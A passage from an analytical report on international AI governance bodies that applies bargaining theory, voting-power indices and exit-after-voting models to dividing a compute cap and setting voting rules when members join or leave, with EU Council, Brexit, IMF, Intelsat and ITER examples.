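In bargaining, population monotonicity requires that no existing member gain when a newcomer arrives and the options stay the same. In *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), another chapter of the book, Thomson and Lensberg describe this as a form of solidarity. The newcomer's claims are as legitimate as anyone's, so all existing members should help meet them.

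The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution passes because a newcomer does not change the best outcome each existing member could get. The smaller group could achieve any fraction t that the larger group can, by giving the newcomer nothing. So t can only fall or stay the same when someone joins, and if it falls, every existing member loses in the same proportion. William Thomson proved in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983) that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies population monotonicity along with anonymity, scale invariance, continuity and a form of Pareto optimality.

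The Nash solution fails, although the 90-unit cap is too simple to show it. Suppose governments A and B share two testing facilities, a larger one with 20 slots a month and a smaller one with 10. Each of A's tests needs a slot at the larger facility only, while each of B's needs one at both. The Nash solution gives them 10 tests each. Then government C joins, whose tests need only the smaller facility.

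| | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10, 10 | 15.8, 4.2, 5.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 13.3, 6.7 | 10, 5, 5 |
| Egalitarian | 10, 10 | 5, 5, 5 |

Under the Nash solution, when C joins, B gives up slots to C at the smaller facility. B then no longer needs the matching slots at the larger one, so they go to A. As a result, B loses more than half of its tests and A gains nearly six. B would have good reason to vote against admitting C, and A to vote in favour.

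The other two solutions avoid this, but they leave slots unused. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, A and B both lose a quarter of their tests, and 5 slots at the larger facility stay empty even though A could use them without taking tests from anyone else. The egalitarian solution leaves 10 slots empty. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) notes that, with three members, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can select an outcome that is worse for some members and better for none. Thomson's theorem therefore needs weak Pareto optimality, which rules out an outcome only if another would be better for every member. Any solution faces the same difficulty in this example, because if B gives up tests to make room for C, the slots B frees at the larger facility either go to A or stay empty.

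| | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency under departure | Yes | No | Only the weaker form |
| Population monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full Pareto optimality | Yes | Not always with three or more members | Not always |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No |

Together, the theorems imply that no solution meeting Lensberg's conditions is both consistent and population monotonic, because only the Nash solution is consistent and it is not population monotonic. A body that divides a single quantity can have both properties, as the cap of 90 units shows. This is a practical reason to settle computing power separately from inspections and funding, although members then lose the chance to trade one for another.

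The egalitarian solution comes closest to having both properties, but it requires a common measure of the members' gains. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides bargain over a tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the EU during accession. If the EU's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, all three solutions set the tariff at one half. Doubling the EU's payoff to 2(1 − t) does not change its preferences, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs stay at one half, but the egalitarian tariff rises to two-thirds. Governments could argue for a long time about which scale to use. A cap measured in units of computing power has an obvious scale, but a unit may be worth far more to one government than to another.

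### When the leaver goes on using computing power

Suppose the largest claimant leaves the four-member agreement and uses the full 80 units it originally claimed. If the world can safely use at most 90 units, only 10 remain for the other three members, whose claims total 100.

| What the largest claimant does | Proportional division for the other three | Equal awards for the other three |
|---|---|---|
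| Leaves its share behind | 18, 27, 45 | 20, 30, 40 |
| Takes its agreed share and uses no more | 10, 15, 25 | 20, 23.3, 23.3 |
| Uses 80 units outside the agreement | 2, 3, 5 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 |

Under proportional division, the three remaining members lose 80% of what they had. If they keep their old shares, they use 50 units together and the member who left uses 80, for a total of 130, which is 40 above the safe limit.

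Neither consistency nor population monotonicity covers this case. Consistency assumes that the leaver keeps exactly what the agreement gave it, which was 40 units under proportional division. Population monotonicity compares the larger group with a smaller one that can use everything, as if the leaver used nothing. Thomson (1985) considers fixed resources in the survey *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population*, but grants that a newcomer may in reality bring resources or change what the others can do. Nash's model also doesn't allow one government to walk away while the other three carry on, because if any member refuses, everybody gets the payoff without an agreement.

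In the theory, a newcomer leaves less for the other members and a departure leaves more. Under a cap on total risk, this is also reversed: a large user takes room away from the others when it leaves and gives some back when it joins. If the government with 80 units outside returned and accepted 40, the other three would go from 2, 3 and 5 units back to 10, 15 and 25. They would gain even by offering it 60, since that would leave them 30 units instead of 10. But the returning government would then have three-quarters of its claim and the members that stayed less than a third of theirs, which neither proportional division nor equal awards would allow.

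This kind of departure matters most for AI because a body does not hold the computing power it divides. A government that leaves takes its data centres with it, whereas a laboratory's bank account would stay with the body. The government's share of the cap was only a promise to use no more than 40 units, and that promise ends with its membership. Unless it has some other reason for restraint, it will probably go back to using as much as it originally wanted, which may tempt other members to follow.

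A body could prepare for a departure by including the leaver's use in its formula. If outsiders use u units, members divide 90 − u by the usual rule. With u at 0, 40 or 80, proportional division gives the three rows of the table. However, the body would need a reliable estimate of u, and nothing is left to divide if outsiders use 90 units or more.

Another option is to hold some of the cap in reserve. Driesen studied solutions that put a fixed ceiling on every member's payoff. Below the ceiling, they raise the worst-off member as far as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. These solutions are consistent, although they waste resources whenever the ceiling is low. With a ceiling of 15 units, the four governments would use 60 of the 90. If one left, the other three would still use 45 between them, and the leaver could use up to 45 before the total passed the safe limit. That would not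 be enough for a leaver that uses 80, but it would give the others some time before they had to cut their own shares. The drawback is that the four would forgo 30 units every year, even if none of them ever left.

All of this assumes that the danger depends on the total computing power in use. If it depends mainly on the largest single training run, a limit on the size of each run would make more sense than a joint cap. A government that left could still do harm by exceeding that limit, but the remaining members would have no shared allowance to divide again.

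## What happens to majorities, weighted votes and vetoes when a member joins or leaves?

A body may have a formula for redividing its cap and costs, but it decides most other matters by vote. When a member joins or leaves, the number of votes needed to pass or block a proposal can change even if the voting rules stay the same. Where some members have more votes than others, a new member can reduce an existing member's share of the votes and yet increase that member's power over decisions.

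### When every member has one vote

The table assumes that every member votes and that the rules measure the required share against the whole membership.

| Members | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 to pass, 4 to block | 6 to pass, 3 to block | 1 to block |
| 9 | 5 to pass, 5 to block | 6 to pass, 4 to block | 1 to block |
| 10 | 6 to pass, 5 to block | 7 to pass, 4 to block | 1 to block |
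| 11 | 6 to pass, 6 to block | 8 to pass, 4 to block | 1 to block |
| 12 | 7 to pass, 6 to block | 8 to pass, 5 to block | 1 to block |

If one of nine members leaves, a two-thirds majority still takes six votes, but three opponents can now block a proposal instead of four. If one of ten members leaves, the requirement falls from seven votes to six, and blocking still takes four. The difference comes from rounding up, since two-thirds of eight is 5.33. In practice, a two-thirds rule requires 75% of the votes with eight members, 67% with nine and 70% with ten.

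Consensus gives every member a veto, so the number of vetoes rises when a member joins and falls when one leaves. If each member independently objects to 5% of proposals, 63% of proposals pass in a body of nine but only 14% in a body of 38. When a member leaves, proposals that only that member opposed can pass.

*Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues, 2018) sets out three ways to reset a voting threshold after a member leaves. The body can keep the same required share of votes, the same required number of votes, or the same number of opposing votes that can be overruled. Suppose a body has nine members with one vote each and requires six votes to pass a decision. If three members leave, the new threshold is four, six or three votes out of six, respectively. If three join instead, it is eight, six or nine out of twelve.

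| What the body keeps constant | Votes needed with 6 members | With 9 | With 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in favour (two-thirds) | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Number in favour (six) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Number of opponents it can overrule (three) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Suppose a body has nine members and needs six votes to pass a proposal, a two-thirds majority. If the requirement stays at six votes, it becomes unanimity when three members leave and only half the membership when three join. If the rule instead lets a proposal pass with up to three opponents, the required share falls when members leave and rises when they join. With six members, three could then pass a proposal and the other three could pass its opposite.

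In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states adopt laws, most decisions need the support of 55% of the states, with a fixed minimum of 15. A European Parliament study of Britain's departure calculated that this minimum would amount to three-quarters of the members in a Union of 20 and unanimity in a Union of 15. With fewer than 15 members, the Council could not pass anything under this rule. A body that expects departures should be careful about writing a fixed number into its charter.

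### Votes and voting power

When members have different numbers of votes, those numbers alone don't show how much influence each member has. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) gives the example of two voters with 2 and 4 votes. If a decision takes 3 votes, the voter with 4 decides everything. If it takes 5, each can block the other, so they are equally powerful.

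The *Banzhaf index*, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. A member is *decisive* in a coalition if the coalition has enough votes with that member and too few without it. If ηᵢ is the number of coalitions in which member i is decisive, its index is

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ).

A member with an index of 25% accounts for a quarter of all the cases in which any member is decisive. The calculation treats every possible coalition as equally likely.

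Suppose member A has three votes and members B and C have two each. A proposal needs four of the seven votes, so any two members can pass it. Each is decisive in two coalitions, so all three have the same index. Then D joins with one vote, and the body raises the requirement to five votes out of eight, again the smallest majority.

| Member | Share of votes before | Power before | Share of votes after | Power after |
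|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/7 (43%) | 1/3 (33%) | 3/8 (38%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| B | 2/7 (29%) | 1/3 (33%) | 2/8 (25%) | 3/12 (25%) |
| C | 2/7 (29%) | 1/3 (33%) | 2/8 (25%) | 3/12 (25%) |
| D | – | – | 1/8 (13%) | 1/12 (8%) |

A has gained power even though its share of the votes has fallen. Before D joined, B and C could pass a proposal without A. Their four votes are now one short, so they need A or D, while A still needs only B or C. The political scientists Steven Brams and Paul Affuso described this *paradox of new members* in 1976.

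A is now decisive in five of the eight coalitions that include it, up from half, so its gain doesn't just come from dividing by a different total. Keeping the old four-vote requirement would not have been a sensible way to prevent this, because B and C could then have passed a proposal while A and D passed its opposite.

A gains power when D joins, while B and C lose it, and D's departure would reverse these changes. The members therefore have reasons to welcome or oppose D that are unrelated to D's policies.

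A member can also have votes but no power. From 1958, in the Council of the European Economic Community (the EU's predecessor), France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision took 12 votes. Since every other member had an even number of votes, the others either reached 12 by themselves or fell at least two short, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. Petróczy, Rogers and Kóczy (2018), in *Brexit*, calculated what would have happened if France had left and the threshold had fallen to nine. Luxembourg's power index would have risen from zero to 13%. Belgium and the Netherlands would have lost some power, leaving each of them at 13% too.

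### What Brexit did to votes in the EU Council

Today each state has one vote in the Council. To pass a law, enough states must vote in favour, and together they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population, as the Council explains in *Qualified majority*. An abstention counts as a vote against. If fewer than four states vote against, the population condition no longer applies, so the three largest states cannot block a law by themselves.

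When Britain left the EU at the end of January 2020, the number of states needed to pass a law fell from 16 out of 28 to 15 out of 27, while the number needed to block one stayed at 13. The population needed to pass a law fell from 334 million to 291 million, and Germany's share of the total rose from 16.1% to 18.5%. The Council had already prepared two population tables in *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2019/2209* (2019), one with Britain and one without. The second took effect the day after Britain left, so ministers never had to argue about which figures to use.

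Each remaining state now made up a larger share of the population and of the membership, but Kirsch and colleagues found that the eight smallest states lost voting power.

| Banzhaf index | With Britain (16 of 28 states) | Without Britain (15 of 27) | Without Britain, if 16 had stayed the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10.19% | 11.89% | 9.92% |
| Poland | 5.07% | 6.54% | 5.66% |
| Netherlands | 3.50% | 3.70% | 3.69% |
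| Ireland | 2.22% | 2.22% | 2.60% |
| Malta | 1.79% | 1.71% | 2.23% |

Large EU states matter mostly because they help a coalition meet the population condition, and small states because they help it reach the required number of states. Brexit lowered that number from 16 of 28 members (57%) to 15 of 27 (just under 56%), so coalitions needed an extra small state less often. If the requirement had stayed at 16, Malta's voting power would have risen by almost a quarter and Germany's would have fallen slightly.

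The size of these effects depends on how power is measured. The *Shapley–Shubik index* measures how often each member would turn a losing coalition into a winning one if members joined in random order. By that index, only the four smallest states lost power, and Poland gained 10% instead of 29%.

Petróczy and colleagues calculated the effects of other departures and found that a departure generally helps the large states if it lowers the number of states required, and the small states if it leaves that number unchanged. If another state left now, the requirement would stay at 15, because 55% of 26 is 14.3. The large states would therefore tend to lose power, although most of them gained from Brexit. If Britain had left before Croatia joined in 2013, its departure would have helped the small states instead.

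New members reverse the pattern. A 28th state would raise the requirement to 16. Kirsch and colleagues calculated that if an independent Scotland joined after Brexit, Germany's power would fall by 11% and Ireland's would rise by 7%, even though Ireland's share of both states and population would fall. Ireland's gain is another example of the paradox of new members, here with the populations of real countries.

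Some rules avoid these reversals. Under the *Jagiellonian Compromise*, a proposal for the Council that governments have never adopted, each state's votes are proportional to the square root of its population. If P₁ to Pₙ are the populations, the required share of the votes is

q = ½ × [1 + √(P₁ + … + Pₙ) / (√P₁ + … + √Pₙ)].

The Council would recalculate q whenever the membership changed. Kirsch and colleagues calculate that Brexit would then have raised every remaining state's power by about 9%, from Germany's to Malta's. Most people would expect this result when a member leaves.

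### Does voting power matter in practice?

These indices can matter even when a body avoids formal votes, as international bodies often do. The European Parliament study found that officials in the Council count possible blocking minorities from the earliest stages of a negotiation. Governments that could form one ask for larger concessions. No proposal had ever failed in a final vote, apparently because the Council does not put a proposal to the vote until enough governments support it. In 2018, more than 43% of its decisions still drew at least one abstention or vote against.

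A more serious objection is that the indices don't account for who agrees with whom. By the Banzhaf index, the Netherlands gained nearly 6% in voting power from Brexit. But the Netherlands, like Sweden and Denmark, had been one of Britain's closest allies in opposing proposals, so it also lost a partner with 13% of the EU's population. To predict the effect of a departure, an AI body would need to look at its members' past positions as well as an index.

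### Redistributing a departing member's seats

Britain's departure also left 73 empty seats in the directly elected European Parliament. The Parliament says that 27 of them went to other countries and the other 46 went into reserve for future enlargements, which reduced the chamber from 751 seats to 705. According to Grosek and Sabbati (2020), 14 states gained seats, including five each for France and Spain and three for Italy, and none lost any. Even for a state that received no extra seats, its share of the chamber rose by 6.5%, so all the continuing members gained, as population monotonicity requires.

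EU leaders agreed on the new distribution of seats in June 2018 but kept the old one in force until Britain left. They held some seats in reserve so that a newcomer could receive seats without other members losing any. In *2024 European elections* (2023), the Parliament announced that 15 of these seats would go to 12 existing members, mainly because of population changes. That left room for 31 more seats under the treaty limit of 751.

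### When votes depend on money or use

Some organisations give more votes to members that pay more or use a service more. Forethought's survey describes three of them. The terms it reports are less certain than the EU figures, because Forethought compiled the survey in about 20 hours, partly from conversations with language models.

At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), votes depend mainly on each country's *quota*. The quota formula includes the size of a country's economy, its openness to trade, how much its foreign income varies, and its reserves. Changing the quotas or amending the Fund's rules takes 85% of the votes, and only the United States can block such a change alone.

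A veto of this kind can disappear as a body grows. If decisions need 85% of the votes, a member with 16.5 out of 100 votes can block them. If newcomers bring another 10 votes, its share falls to 15%, and the others have exactly the 85% they need to outvote it. A departure can create a veto in the same way. A member with 14 out of 100 votes has no veto, but it gets one if members with a total of seven votes leave, because its share rises to just over 15%.

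A country with a veto over quotas can also use it to protect that veto. Forethought reports that the 85% requirement is blocking changes at the IMF, even though China has too few votes and the United States too many. Druschke and Nievas (2026) calculated in *The Global Democratic Deficit* that IMF voting power costs low-income countries 26 times as much relative to the size of their economies. High-income countries hold 70% of the votes.

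Intelsat, which ran a global satellite communications system, based votes on each member's use of the system. Under its first agreements, from 1964 to 1973, newcomers could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and the other members' shares shrank in proportion. This guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. The most important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so that some European members would have to agree. After 60 days, decisions on budgets, contracts and launches needed only 8.5% in addition to the American votes.

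This protection for the Europeans would have weakened as Intelsat grew. Once newcomers held their full 17%, the United States could have got the extra 12.5% it needed from them alone. Later agreements limited the United States to 40% of the votes however much it used the satellites. They also let Intelsat's board make major decisions with either two-thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three of its members.

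ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, gives the EU 45.6% of the votes and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States 9.1% each, in line with their contributions. In effect, the EU has five votes and each of the others has one. Forethought did not find the threshold for ordinary decisions, but if it were a simple majority, the other six could outvote the EU by six to five. If one of them left and took its vote with it, the remaining five could only tie with the EU, which would gain a veto without gaining any votes. ITER requires unanimity to admit a member, change how members share costs, or adopt the system of weights, so any member can block a rebalancing of the votes.

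An AI body that weighted votes by computing power would face the same difficulties, and its weights could change much faster than those based on national income. It would need to decide in advance how often to update the weights and whether to change the thresholds too.

### More members, harder decisions

All these rules involve a trade-off between what Posner and Sykes call *decision costs* and *exploitation costs*. Decision costs are the time and concessions needed to get enough members to agree. Exploitation costs are the losses of members who have to accept a decision they voted against. A higher threshold raises decision costs because more states must agree, and it lowers exploitation costs because fewer states can be outvoted.

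Adding members changes this balance even if the threshold stays the same. The table gives the share of possible coalitions that are large enough to pass a proposal when each member has one vote. This share is also the chance that a proposal passes if every member decides by tossing a coin. The square-root rule is the Jagiellonian threshold for n members with equal populations, which simplifies to (n + √n)/2 votes.

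| Members | Simple majority | Square-root rule | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 votes, 50.0% | 6 votes, 25.4% | 6 votes, 25.4% |
| 16 | 9 votes, 40.2% | 10 votes, 22.7% | 11 votes, 10.5% |
| 25 | 13 votes, 50.0% | 15 votes, 21.2% | 17 votes, 5.4% |
| 36 | 19 votes, 43.4% | 21 votes, 20.3% | 24 votes, 3.3% |

With nine members, the square-root rule and the two-thirds rule are identical. With 36 members, six times as many coalitions are large enough to win under the square-root rule as under the two-thirds rule. A body that starts with a two-thirds threshold could therefore stay roughly as able to act by gradually lowering the threshold towards one half as it grows. WAICO's Council keeps its two-thirds rule whether it has three members or 38.

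However, treating votes as coin tosses exaggerates the problem. Petróczy and Csató think it more realistic, at least for the EU, to assume that some proposals appeal to nearly everyone and others to almost no one. In their preferred model, each proposal has a level of appeal p, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and every member supports it with probability p. Any number of votes in favour, from none to all, is then equally likely. Under a two-thirds rule, 40% of proposals pass with nine members and 35% with 36. On that assumption, growth makes proposals only slightly less likely to pass. A body has a strong reason to lower its threshold only if newcomers' interests differ from those of existing members.

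Lowering a threshold also reduces some members' power. In the EU Council, 13.2% of the possible coalitions can pass a law. Petróczy and Csató tested many combinations of the state and population thresholds and found some that raised this figure to 20.8% while changing no state's Shapley–Shubik index by more than 3.5%. But every combination that made laws easier to pass reduced the power of either most states or states with most of the population. In 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed setting both thresholds at 60%. That would require the support of 17 states, which would help small states and make laws harder to pass.

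### What international organisations choose

In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) collected the original voting rules of 266 international organisations founded since 1944. About 45% started with majority voting, 35% with unanimity or consensus, and 20% with weighted votes.

Founders seem to take seriously the difficulty of reaching decisions in a large group. In Blake and Payton's model, an organisation that is not a bank, a commodity body, a security body or another economic organisation, and has no major power among its founders, has about a 50% chance of choosing unanimity with five founding members and a 25% chance with 15. Beyond 40 members, the chance is close to zero, and majority voting is chosen more than 90% of the time. Security organisations are 48 percentage points more likely to require unanimity, and banks are 76 points more likely to weight votes. An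 AI body with authority over safety would somewhat resemble a security organisation, which suggests that its members would insist on vetoes even though vetoes make decisions harder to reach as the body grows.

These figures describe the rules organisations chose at the start, so they don't show what a small body with a unanimity rule does when it later becomes large. Blake and Payton note that organisations very rarely replace their voting system. Smaller changes, such as redistributing weights, are more common. A body that expects to grow would therefore do well to agree at the start on the thresholds it will use later, when members don't yet know whom a change will help.

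No arrangement fully removes the trade-off. Posner and Sykes conclude in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* that all the major systems are unsatisfactory in some way. They suggest that *quadratic voting*, in which members buy votes at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought, could solve the problem in theory, but they consider it too unfamiliar to be adopted soon.

States that might be outvoted often want a right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those that decided by majority or weighted vote than in those that required unanimity. They regard the right to leave as insurance for weak states, which may join on good terms and later be in the minority.

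## What happens when members can leave because of a vote?

When one member leaves over a decision, others may follow, including some that liked the decision but don't want to belong to a smaller body. Members that foresee this have to judge a proposal partly by who would remain after it passed. This problem is broader than participation, which covers only a voter's choice to stay away from a vote.

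*On Exiting After Voting* (Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues, 2003) models the problem in two stages. First, the members choose an option x by some voting procedure. Then, knowing the result, each member stays or leaves. The outcome is a pair [S, x], where S is the set of members that stay. Each member ranks all possible pairs, so it can care about who else stays as well as the decision. Membership is voluntary, so the body can't force a member to stay or expel one. The model also assumes that a member that leaves no longer cares what the body decides or who belongs to it.

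### Working out who leaves

Suppose five AI developers, A to E, vote on a rule requiring outside experts to test new models before release. All five are content with the body as it is. If the rule passes, A will leave whatever the others do. B will stay only in a group of five, C only in a group of at least four, and D and E only in a group of at least two.

The *exit set* contains all members that end up leaving after a decision, including those that leave because others did. The procedure for finding it starts with the full group and removes every member that would rather leave than stay. It then repeats this check on the smaller group until no remaining member wants to leave.

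| Round | Group at the start | Who leaves | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | A | Cannot accept the rule |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | B | Needs a group of five |
| 3 | C, D, E | C | Needs a group of at least four |
| 4 | D, E | Nobody | Both accept a group of two |

The exit set is therefore A, B and C, although only A objects to the rule itself. If the developers voted only on the rule's merits, it would pass by four to one. But B and C would then leave a body they had been happy to belong to. If they foresee this, they will vote against the rule, and with A they can defeat it by three to two. A milder rule that A could accept would keep all five developers in, so D and E might do better to propose that.

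With the same thresholds, recruiting one replacement for A can bring back two other members. Suppose the rule has passed and only D and E remain. A sixth developer, F, which would accept the rule in a group of any size, now joins. The group then has three members, so C would return as the fourth and B as the fifth.

### Leaving because others might leave

D and E would both like to stay together, but each may leave if it expects the other to, because it would rather leave than stay alone. If both leave, neither can do better by changing only its own decision. Berga and colleagues call this a *panic equilibrium*, in which some members leave only because they expect one another to, even though they would all prefer to stay together.

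Panic is possible when members decide simultaneously and in private, for example by choosing whether to pay an annual membership fee, but not when they decide publicly and one at a time. Suppose D has to announce its decision before E, and both know that A, B and C will leave. D can work out that if it stays, E will have the company it needs and will stay too, so both stay.

When members announce publicly and in turn whether they will leave, the members that leave are exactly the exit set, whatever the order of the announcements. Under any other exit procedure, the exit set still leaves in every equilibrium, but panic can make other members leave too. The outcome without panic is better for some members than any panic outcome and worse for none. A body could therefore protect itself against panic by asking members to announce their decisions in turn after a divisive vote. This works only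 if members know one another's preferences fairly well and cannot go back on their announcements.

These results also assume that, for any decision, every member prefers a larger group to a smaller one. Berga and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails and no membership is stable. Three members, P, Q and R, have adopted a proposal that P cannot accept, so P leaves. Q wants to stay only if R stays, but R wants to stay only if Q leaves.

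- If Q has to decide before R, Q leaves, because R would otherwise go and leave Q alone. R then stays.
- If R has to decide before Q, R leaves, because Q would otherwise stay too. Q then leaves as well, and nobody is left.
- If Q and R decide at the same time, one of them will always wish it had chosen differently.

A member that wants another to leave also has a new reason to vote dishonestly. It might support a rule it considers bad because the rule will drive the other member out. The assumption that every member prefers a larger group excludes this motive.

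### Why new members may need unanimous approval

Admitting a new member can also cause an existing one to leave. Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues (2004), in *Stability and Voting by Committees with Exit*, asked which admission rules avoid this. They looked for a rule with three properties:

- It is *strategy-proof*, meaning that no member can ever gain by misreporting its preferences.
- It is *stable*, meaning that no member that stays would rather leave, and no founding member that has left would rather return.
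- It admits every candidate that all the founding members want and rejects every candidate that none of them wants.

Only one rule has all three. It admits a candidate if every founding member approves, and no founding member ever leaves.

In a body of five that admits candidates with four votes, for example, four members could admit a candidate that the fifth finds so objectionable that it would rather leave. But a rule with these properties can never drive a founding member out, because that member could then gain by lying. It could claim to find every candidate intolerable, and the rule would have to keep the member in a body it was willing to belong to. Guaranteeing that nobody leaves therefore requires giving each member a veto over each candidate.

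The drawback is that a mild objection can keep out a candidate that everyone else wants. If the body instead let members block only candidates they could not tolerate, a member with a mild objection would have good reason to exaggerate it.

Berga and colleagues note that NATO and regional trade associations generally require unanimous or nearly unanimous approval for new members. GPAI also admits countries by consensus. The theorem gives these organisations a reason to have such rules, though it doesn't show that they chose them for that reason.

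The result also applies to a body that is choosing policies instead of members. If the "candidates" are a testing rule, a reporting duty and a shared laboratory, each would need unanimous support. The result assumes that each member regards each candidate or policy as good or bad regardless of what else the body adopts, that members do not care about the body once they are outside it, and that at the start no member wants to leave.

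Without this last condition, there may be no stable membership. In another of the paper's examples, P likes R but cannot stand Q, Q likes P but cannot stand R, and R likes Q but cannot stand P. If all three belong, R leaves to get away from P. P then leaves to get away from Q, and R comes back to join Q. Q leaves to get away from R, P returns to join R, and so on without end.

Most organisations don't require unanimity for everything, so their members may have to anticipate several departures. In an example from the 2003 paper, one vote is enough to admit a candidate. P mildly likes candidate X, and Q mildly likes candidate Y. Admitting either candidate would make R leave, whom Q values highly, and admitting both would also make S leave, whom P values highly.

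If P votes for X, R leaves. Q has lost R anyway, so it may as well vote for Y. That would drive out S, so P withdraws its vote for X. Q can then keep R by withdrawing its vote for Y, after which P can vote for X again. The members never settle unless some of them cast votes that can only hurt them.

Moderate dislikes cause this trouble. Neither X nor Y alone would make S leave, but the two together would. *An Undominated Nash Equilibrium for Voting by Committees with Exit* (Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues, 2007) proves that a sensible equilibrium exists if members have only extreme dislikes, for candidates that would always make them leave, or mild ones, for candidates that never affect whether they stay. The proof applies to voting rules that give no member a veto, and it again assumes that members prefer more of the existing members to stay.

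### Would the remaining members vote the same way?

After some members leave, those that remain may want to vote again. When a body divides a cap or a bill, consistency under departure means that the remaining members would reach the same result. *On Societies Choosing Social Outcomes, and their Memberships* (Bergantiños, Massó and Neme, 2018) extends this requirement to voting.

In their model, members vote on *packages*, each of which combines an option with a list of the members that will remain. If the rule f selects the package (S, x) from the full list of rankings R, consistency requires

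f(R|S) = (S, x),

where R|S is the list of rankings for the members in S, restricted to packages that involve only them. When the remaining members apply the rule again, they must choose the same option and all stay.

Plurality voting and the Borda count both fail. The paper's example has six members and five options, a to e. Members 1, 2 and 3 all want to keep the full group, but each prefers a different option. Members 4 and 5 most want option d without member 6, and member 6 most wants option e with the full group. Plurality selects d without member 6, because two members rank that outcome first and no other outcome is ranked first by more than one.

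Once member 6 is out, members 1, 2 and 3 can no longer have their favourite packages. All three have the same second choice, option a without member 6, so a now beats d by three votes to two.

| Package | Plurality, six members | Plurality, five members | Borda, six members | Borda, five members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option d without member 6 | 2 | 2 | 794 | 397 |
| Option a without member 6 | 0 | 3 | 789 | 398 |

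The Borda count reverses its decision for a different reason. Members 4 and 5 rank three other packages between d and a, so each initially gives d four points more than a. All three packages include member 6. When those packages disappear, each of the two members gives d only one point more than a, and d loses its lead.

In this example, Member 6 would have liked to stay, so the case resembles an expulsion more than a voluntary departure. The same thing could still happen after a voluntary departure, because options that depended on the departed member would also drop out.

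### How approval voting avoids a second vote

Under *approval voting*, each member votes for as many options as it likes, and the option with the most votes wins. Bergantiños and colleagues show that a version of approval voting is consistent if each member may vote only for packages that include it and that every member on the package's list prefers to leaving.

All the votes for the winning package then come from members that stay. When they vote again, the winner keeps every vote and no other package gains any, so the result stands. Choosing the Condorcet winner is also consistent if one package beats every other in head-to-head votes, but it can fail when there are ties or cycles.

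Under these restrictions, though, this version of approval voting just selects the largest group that can stay together, because each package gets a vote from every member on its list and from nobody else. Among the five developers, keeping the present arrangements would get five votes and the testing rule only two, because only D and E could stay together under it.

If several versions of the rule were acceptable to all five developers, they would tie with five votes each. The paper's tie-break then lets one member, named in advance, pick its favourite. Consistency would save the developers a second vote, but one of them could choose the rule for all five. They would probably do better to use the approval vote to find which versions would keep everyone in, and then choose among those by majority.

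### Members that choose future voters

So far, members have looked ahead only to the departures that follow a single vote. In a lasting body, today's members also choose who will vote on later questions. *Dynamic Voting in Clubs* (Roberts 2015, first circulated in 1999) studies this for clubs that decide their own size by majority vote. Its examples include the European Union and NATO.

Roberts assumes that people enter the club in a fixed order and that those who enter later prefer a larger club. He proves that the club always moves to the size that its median member, the one in the middle of this order, would choose after taking later votes into account. The club eventually stops changing size, but its median member at that point may prefer a different size.

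Suppose a club has 13 members and its median member thinks 12 would be ideal. If the club shrank to 12, though, a new median member would cut it to 10 and keep it there. If it grew to 14, the new median member would expand it to 15. The table shows the present median member's loss from each choice, measured as the squared distance from 12.

| Choice now | Cost in the first year | Cost in every later year |
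|---|---|---|
| Cut to 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Stay at 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Grow to 14 | 4 | 9 |

The median member prefers to keep the club at 13 members unless they value next year less than a quarter as much as this year. The club is stable at this size because any change would lead to a further, worse change.

In a body that shares costs equally, the median member almost always wants more members. If nine governments split a $9 million laboratory bill, for example, adding a tenth would cut each share from $1 million to $900,000. If such a body stops growing, its median member may still want more members but fear that the newcomers would vote to admit many more.

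*Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 1998) models a body in which a single vote is enough to admit a candidate and nobody leaves. A member may still delay admitting a candidate it likes. Suppose the body will exist for two years, and its only founder likes a candidate who would in turn admit someone the founder dislikes. The founder gains 1 for each year with the friend and loses slightly more than 1 for each year with the enemy. Admitting the friend at once brings two years with the friend and one with the enemy, for a total slightly below 1. If the founder waits until the second year, it gets exactly 1, because the body ends before the friend can vote.

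Barberà and colleagues also found cases where members vote for candidates they dislike. If there are enough candidates that everybody dislikes, members can even enforce an agreement by threatening to admit them all if anyone breaks it. This is possible only because one vote is enough to admit a candidate, and few international bodies would let a single government do that.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, developed a more general theory that covers changes in voting rules as well as membership. They found that, when people care enough about the future, an arrangement is stable unless a group prefers another stable arrangement and has the power to bring it about. An unstable arrangement won't replace a stable one, even if everyone would prefer it.

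Their main example is a ruling elite that refuses a limited reform because it would lead to full democracy. The same reasoning could apply to governments deciding whether to give AI developers a limited vote. Suppose the governments get a benefit of 5 a year from the present body and would get 8 with the reform, because the developers would share more information. But the developers could then use their votes to take control, which would leave the governments with 2 a year.

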